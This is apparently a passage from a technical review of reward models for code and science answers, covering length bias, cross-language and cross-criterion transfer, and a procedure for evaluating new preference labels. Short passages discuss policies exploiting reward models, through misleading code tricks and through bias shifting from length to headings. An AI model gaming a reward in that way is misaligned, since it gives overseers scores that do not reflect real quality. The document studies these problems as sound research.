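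Changing the training data looks more promising. The Multilingual reward model had the smallest length gap in its data and the highest hard score, which suggests that developers could reduce the bias by selecting pairs in which the preferred answer is not usually the longer one. No one has tested this on the Code subset while keeping the prompts and annotators the same. If longer programs really do handle more cases, this selection would also discard valid labels along with biased ones.

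*RightDiff*'s instruction to ignore length had mixed results when its reward model was used to train a policy. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the policy's win rate rose from 33.5% to 47.1%, but after a statistical correction for length it rose less than half as much, from 36.2% to 42.5%. That was the best corrected score among the methods compared, though only 1.0 point above a policy trained with an ordinary Skywork reward model. The correction also lowered the Skywork policy's score by less (3.3 points against 4.6), so the results don't support the project's claim that its method is especially resistant to length bias.

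*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting a single bias can strengthen another by redirecting the pressure of training. The Multilingual policy shows how this could happen. Its answers became 5% shorter and used fewer list items, but had 67% more headings. In its training data, preferred responses had more than 3.5 times as many headings as rejected ones. A project that corrects its reward model for length should also count headings, bold text and code comments in the policy's answers before and after training.

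## Transfer to other programming languages, criteria and fields

No project can afford specialist labels for every programming language, evaluation criterion and scientific field. A reward model trained on Python code may therefore have to score Go code, one trained to tell working programs from broken ones may have to judge readability, and one trained on mathematics may have to score chemistry answers.

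### Where existing reward models fail on code

*Themis* provides the most detailed evidence on code. The project trained reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, built from Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. Each model trained first on more than 110,000 mostly general preference pairs, then on more than 350,000 code pairs. Most code pairs came with an instruction telling the model which single criterion to judge, such as security.

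The project tested its models and about 45 others on 8,866 pairs covering five criteria and eight programming languages. The table compares two Themis models with three others. Athene-RM-70B had the best overall score of the existing models. Skywork-Reward-V2, with 8 billion parameters, starts from the same language model as the smaller Themis model in the table. AceMath-72B specialises in mathematics.

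| Criterion | Pairs | AceMath 72B | Skywork V2 8B | Athene 70B | Themis 8B | Themis 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 4,778 | 84.8% | 87.3% | 87.7% | 91.8% | 94.3% |
| Execution speed | 1,309 | 61.7% | 64.6% | 67.1% | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Memory use | 289 | 53.3% | 71.6% | 77.2% | 92.0% | 95.2% |
| Readability and maintainability | 1,499 | 59.2% | 75.1% | 75.5% | 86.1% | 87.6% |
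| Security | 991 | 56.2% | 75.0% | 78.3% | 93.3% | 94.6% |

Existing reward models judge correctness much better than other criteria. Training on mathematics transfers to judging whether code is correct, but AceMath's accuracy is close to chance on memory use and security. Even on correctness, the models do best on familiar exercises. Skywork-Reward-V2 got 98.9% of pairs right on one widely used set of short problems, but only 77.5% on bug fixes from real projects.

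Generative reward models did badly in *Themis*, although they outperformed scalar models on code in the HelpSteer3-Preference experiments. *Themis* had them score each program separately, and a model that can output only a few different scores often gives both programs the same one. Their low results therefore don't show how well they would choose between two programs shown together.

The Themis models have an advantage on this benchmark because many of its pairs come from GitHub commits selected by the same procedure as the models' training data. The advantage matters most for readability, where 1,371 of the 1,499 pairs come from commits. The 32-billion-parameter model got 90.2% of those right, but only 59.4% of the other 128, which are maintainability fixes confirmed by a static analyser. On the same 128 pairs, Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 54.7% and the smallest Themis model scored 65.6%. The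 readability result may therefore reflect familiarity with this kind of commit more than a general ability to judge readable code.

The security result is more convincing. The benchmark includes 173 pairs from the Amazon study, where developers saw no difference between most of the secure and insecure programs. The largest Themis model chose the secure program in 96.0% of these pairs, compared with 65.9% for Skywork-Reward-V2. But the Themis model's training data included other security fixes written by language models, which probably helped.

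### From one criterion to another

To measure transfer between criteria, the project trained separate 8-billion-parameter models on the pairs for one criterion at a time:

| Training pairs | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 90.3% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 62.3% | 75.6% |
| Speed only | 74.9% | 82.7% | 66.5% | 60.2% | 69.3% |
| Memory only | 70.0% | 67.8% | 83.7% | 56.3% | 68.7% |
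| Readability only | 76.6% | 60.2% | 70.6% | 71.1% | 67.7% |
| Security only | 78.7% | 60.1% | 73.1% | 58.8% | 87.3% |
| All five, criterion not named | 90.6% | 80.8% | 91.0% | 82.1% | 91.9% |
| All five, criterion named | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |

Labels about correctness are a poor substitute for labels about readability or speed. The correctness-only model was almost as good as the full model on correctness, but about 24 points worse on readability and 25 points worse on speed. It was also well behind Skywork-Reward-V2 on readability, even though that model's training data are mostly general preferences. The single-criterion sets differ in size, so some of the weaker results, such as those for memory, may be partly due to having fewer pairs.

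The model trained on everything beat each single-criterion model on that model's own criterion. Learning to value security, for example, didn't make it worse at judging speed. Naming the criterion helped most with readability, where it added 4.0 points.

The largest improvement was in readability, where adding the other four criteria raised accuracy from 71.1% to 86.1%. Fixing bugs and tidying code often go together, so the model may have learned about readability from the other pairs. But it may also have learned what the later version of a file tends to look like, because the later version is the preferred one in every commit pair. The weak result on the 128 independent pairs makes this second explanation more plausible.

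The general preferences in the first stage also raised overall accuracy from 85.1% to 87.2% in a version of the 8-billion-parameter model without the project's auxiliary losses. Correctness improved by 3.0 points, while speed and memory use hardly changed.

### What this implies for human labels

Annotators made very few of the labels behind these results. HelpSteer3 contributed only 1,452 pairs, all to the general stage. The experiments therefore don't show how accurate a reward model would be if specialists had labelled the same programs.

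They do support having human labellers record criteria separately. A reward model can learn several criteria at once if each label identifies its criterion, and a single overall choice doesn't provide that information.

The results also suggest that money for specialists is better spent on judging readability than security or speed. The commit labels transferred worst for readability, and no test can determine which version is more readable. Specialists often miss security flaws, and a test can measure a program's speed more accurately than they can. A project could start by asking specialists to compare the readability of a few hundred of the commit pairs without telling them which version came later. If they often preferred the earlier version, the project would know not to rely on commit labels for readability.

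### To programming languages without labels

*Themis* also trained 8-billion-parameter models on 50,000 pairs each, from all eight languages, from Python alone or from Java alone:

| Language tested | Trained on all eight | Trained on Python | Trained on Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 85.2% | 86.0% | 81.4% |
| JavaScript | 83.6% | 83.4% | 82.1% |
| Java | 87.1% | 73.5% | 87.9% |
| C | 84.6% | 72.1% | 80.3% |
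| C++ | 83.6% | 69.8% | 79.6% |
| C# | 82.9% | 69.5% | 78.5% |
| Go | 88.0% | 72.6% | 75.4% |

Python labels transferred almost perfectly to JavaScript and nearly as well to Ruby, but lost 12 to 15 points on the other five languages. The project points out that Python, JavaScript and Ruby check types while a program runs, whereas the other five check them before it runs. The results for Java labels fit this explanation less well, because they transferred better to JavaScript than to C#, which is much more like Java, and lost nearly 13 points on Go.

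Compared with using all 50,000 labels on Python or Java alone, spreading them over eight languages lowered the score on that language by less than one point. This is a strong argument for covering several languages when the number of labels is fixed. The most useful additions to a Python set would be languages that handle types differently.

Modern language models are pretrained on a great deal of code in all of these languages, so the languages were new to the reward models only as preference data. Transfer to a rarely used language could be harder. The test pairs also differ between languages. All 188 C# pairs come from commits, for example, while the C++ pairs include many contest programs, so comparisons along a row are safer than comparisons down a column.

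### Resistance to misleading code

Training pushes a policy toward whatever raises its score, so a reward model also has to avoid being fooled by programs that seem better than they are. *Themis* tested this with pairs of correct and incorrect programs containing tricks known to fool automatic judges. In a separate test, each reward model ranked 40 solutions to a contest problem and received a score out of 100 for how well it placed fully correct ones in its top ten.

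| Reward model | Ordinary pairs | Python pairs with tricks | Ranking Python solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis 0.6B | 79.3% | 53.1% | 86.8 |
| Themis 8B | 89.8% | 74.5% | 96.3 |
| Themis 32B | 91.8% | 83.0% | 97.4 |
| CodeScaler 8B | 79.1% | 75.4% | 96.4 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 80.0% | 57.7% | 91.4 |
| Athene 70B | 81.2% | 54.5% | 29.3 |

Model size mattered far more for the misleading pairs than for ordinary ones. The smallest Themis model did little better than guessing on the misleading pairs, though it did respectably on the main benchmark. Athene, the best existing model on ordinary pairs, was the worst in the table at ranking solutions.

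Training on several criteria doesn't explain the resistance to tricks, because CodeScaler, which specialises in judging whether contest programs are correct, did about as well as the Themis model of the same size. The project only ranked existing programs and didn't train a policy, which could have produced new tricks.

### From mathematics to other fields

Step-level labels are expensive, so it would help if labels on mathematics also improved the scoring of answers in other subjects. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 fields. A small Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the most common answer served as the baseline. The researchers then weighted each solution's vote by its lowest step score. If three solutions gave answer A with lowest scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and two gave answer B with 0.9 and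 0.8, B would win by 1.7 to 0.6.

The best of the step-level models they tested had trained on PRM800K, OpenAI's human labels for competition mathematics:

| Field | Most common answer | With mathematics-trained weights | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 67.2% | 4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | 61.5% | 2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | 60.7% | 2.0 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 75.7% | 0.3 |
| Law | 35.9% | 36.3% | 0.4 |
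| History | 49.2% | 49.4% | 0.2 |

The benefit extended to sciences that involve calculation, though it was limited even in physics and chemistry, and it almost disappeared in other fields. With about 150 questions per field, a gain of 0.3 points is less than one more correct answer. In fields close to mathematics, using the mathematics-trained models to pick a single best solution, instead of to weight the votes, worked no better than taking the most common answer.

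Zeng and colleagues then trained VersaPRM on about 84,000 solutions from all 14 fields. A larger Llama model, given the correct answers, marked the first wrong step in each solution. By the researchers' own checks, about 75% of these labels were right. In law, VersaPRM improved on choosing the most common answer by 7.9 points, compared with 1.3 for the mathematics-trained model.

A control compared two training sets of equal size, one with only the mathematics questions and one drawn at random from all fields. The mixed set gave better results outside mathematics and slightly better ones in mathematics too. Familiarity with the question format can't explain the difference, since both sets used the same format. The result shows the value of collecting labels from many fields, but the test covered the same 14 fields as the mixed training data, so it doesn't show that such labels help in a field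 left out of training.

*ContextPRM* (2025) tried to make step-level labels transfer better by training a model to judge whether each step follows coherently from the previous ones, rather than whether the step is correct by itself. The paper reports consistent gains outside mathematics. However, a coherent argument can still start from a false claim, which is a common error in science answers.

Step labels may not be worth their cost outside mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared four kinds of reward model across 14 fields. Among models that output only scores, those trained on whole answers did as well as those trained on steps. Generative models that judged the whole answer were the most reliable and improved results in every field. OpenAI's finding that step labels work better came from mathematics, with some support from physics and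 chemistry exams, so it may not apply to projects in biology or medicine.

### Forum votes from mathematics

Preferences about whole answers seem to transfer more widely than step labels do. In *WorldPM*, a project of Alibaba and Fudan University, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on votes from question-and-answer forums. A model trained on votes from many Stack Exchange forums scored 84.4% on RewardBench and 72.5% on RM-Bench. One trained only on the mathematics forum scored 83.3% and 75.0%, and one trained on Reddit votes scored 77.0% and 60.7%.

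Votes from a mathematics forum probably transfer to other subjects because readers reward correct answers that also address the question and explain the solution well, and people value these qualities outside mathematics too.

The team then trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. More data made models of every size better at spotting planted errors and irrelevant answers. On six tests that used questions with a known answer, the 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't improve on any. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on one coding test but got worse on another and on the science questions in GPQA. Only the largest model improved on all six. More data didn't help models of any size predict people's subjective choices.

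The votes were most useful as preparation for a small set of human labels. The team trained 72-billion-parameter models on existing preference datasets, with and without the forum stage. These scores include a correction for style, so they aren't comparable with RM-Bench scores from other studies:

| Test | 7,000 human-labelled pairs | The same, after forum votes | 800,000 mixed pairs | The same, after forum votes |
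|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench code | 60.8% | 69.3% | 72.2% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench mathematics | 72.8% | 77.7% | 87.8% | 86.2% |
| GPQA science questions | 57.7% | 59.6% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Choices by Chatbot Arena users | 64.8% | 66.7% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

The forum stage added 8.6 points on code with 7,000 human-labelled pairs, but only 1.3 with 800,000. A project that can afford only a few thousand specialist labels should therefore start from a reward model already trained on plentiful preference data. The gain on science questions was small in both cases, even though Stack Exchange has science forums.

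### Merging a reward model with a specialist model

An earlier approach gave a reward model knowledge of a field without any preference labels from it. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, took a general reward model and a language model trained on mathematics, both derived from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and averaged their parameters:

merged = 0.35 × mathematics model + 0.65 × reward model

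The merged model kept the reward model's scoring layer unchanged. Merging raised accuracy on the mathematics part of RewardBench from 68.2% to 85.2% and on the code part from 78.9% to 84.1%, but lowered accuracy on difficult conversational pairs from 47.6% to 44.7%. When the model chose among 16 answers to school mathematics problems, the share of correct choices rose from 35.3% to 40.5%. A similar merge with a coding model improved accuracy on code pairs but didn't help the model choose better programs.

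Merging the five single-criterion models in *Themis* worked much less well, scoring 77.1% overall, compared with 87.9% for one model trained on all five sets without naming the criterion. *Themis* suggests that the separate reward models had learned scores on different scales, so averaging them mixed incompatible numbers. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem because only one of their two models produced scores. Their models were small and old by current standards, and they didn't train a policy. Merging takes so little compute that it is worth trying as a baseline, but it can add only knowledge the specialist model already has, not what people in the field prefer.

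### Effects on general conversation

Technical training could make a reward model worse at judging ordinary conversation. The 8-billion-parameter Themis model scored 93.7% on the original RewardBench, close to Skywork-Reward-V2's 94.8%. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor, Themis scored 65.9%, 11 points below Skywork-Reward-V2's 76.9%.

The code pairs may not have caused this gap. *Themis* doesn't report how its models scored after the general stage alone, and Skywork-Reward-V2 learned from millions more general pairs. CodeScaler, which also specialises in code, scored 76.5% on RewardBench 2, so a reward model can specialise in code without losing much general accuracy. A project can check the effect in its own data by testing the reward model on general pairs before and after adding the technical ones to the training set.

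### When the right answer depends on who is asking

All the benchmarks so far assume that one response in each pair is better for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested reward models without this assumption. Language models wrote four answers to the same question that differed in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a model then wrote a version of the question that the answer would suit best. For example, one answer about armed robbery suited someone who wanted a precise legal definition, and another suited a safety workshop for teenagers.

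The test has 1,097 sets of four answers. The best of 24 reward models chose the intended answer 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In pairwise comparisons, the best score was 69.97%. Scalar models did worst on mathematics and code. Skywork-Reward-V2 chose the intended answer 42.0% of the time there, compared with 56.1% in chat. Zhou and Li had checked the mathematical answers and run the programs, so the models couldn't choose by finding an error.

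The preferences in *RMGAP* come from a language model, which decided which answer suited each request, and people inspected only a fifth of the sets. A real user might be happy with two of the four answers. But the requests stated what the user wanted, so a reward model that chose the wrong style half the time was often judging answers by a general standard of quality instead of by the request.

The same can happen with technical preference labels. A student who asks how to compute a median may want a comment on every step, while a developer who asks for a function to paste into a program may want none. If annotators preferred the commented version in nearly all the pairs in a dataset, the reward model will probably prefer it for both users. A project can counter this by showing annotators the same two correct programs, one commented and one not, under both requests. The preferred program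 should then change with the request, and a reward model can predict both labels only by using the request.

### Testing a new set of technical labels

Suppose a project has collected 3,000 pairs of Rust programs and wants to know what they add. The following procedure avoids the main problems in the experiments described above:

1. Set aside 1,000 of the Rust pairs before training, most of them for testing and the rest for validation. Keep all pairs from one prompt, code repository or contest problem on the same side of the split. Include some pairs from a source that the training data don't use at all.
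2. Train on sets of equal size. One reward model could get 4,000 general pairs, another 2,000 general and 2,000 Python pairs, and a third 2,000 general and 2,000 Rust pairs. Comparing the last two shows whether Rust labels add anything to labels on other code. Each model should train for the same number of steps.
3. Test on Rust, on a language that none of the sets contains, on a science field and on general conversation.
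4. Separate style from substance. Report accuracy separately for pairs in which the preferred answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter, and score code pairs again with the comments removed.
5. Repeat each training run with several random seeds, which change such things as the order of the data. Choose checkpoints on a separate validation set, never on the test pairs.
6. Train a small policy with the best new reward model and with the baseline.

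*WorldPM* shows why the fourth step matters. Early in training, its reward model judged 82% of pairs correctly when the longer answer had won and 57% when it had not. If the longer answer won in 80% of test pairs, overall accuracy would be 77%, which would hide how much the model relied on length.

The number of test pairs determines how small a difference the project can detect. Both reward models judge the same pairs, so only the pairs on which exactly one of them is right tell them apart. Let q be the share of such pairs and d the true difference in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the project needs about

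n = 7.85 × q / d²

test pairs. For a difference of five points, d is 0.05:

| Pairs on which exactly one model is right | Test pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 310 |
| 20% | About 630 |
| 30% | About 940 |

At 20%, a project using the 42 coding pairs in JudgeBench could reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more. If a random 10% of the test labels are wrong, a true difference of five points will look like four, and the project will need about 980 pairs instead of 630 to detect it.

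At the $15 per label assumed in the sample budget, 630 specialist labels would cost $9,450 for each language or field tested. Unit tests can supply most of the correctness labels, so specialists can spend their time on readability and other matters of judgement.

More test pairs don't reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose accuracy varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so a gap of three or four points could easily be luck. Averaging five runs of each model reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.9 points.

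In the policy run, both policies should start from the same model and train on the same prompts for the same number of steps. The project can then test both on the same 400 programming tasks with hidden tests, which is enough to detect a difference of about six percentage points in pass rate if exactly one policy passes on 20% of the tasks. It should also record answer length and the number of comments, and have specialists compare answers of similar length without knowing which policy wrote them. If the new reward model is more accurate on held-out pairs but its policy passes no more tests and specialists don't prefer its programs, the project should look for a shortcut in the labels before paying for more of them.
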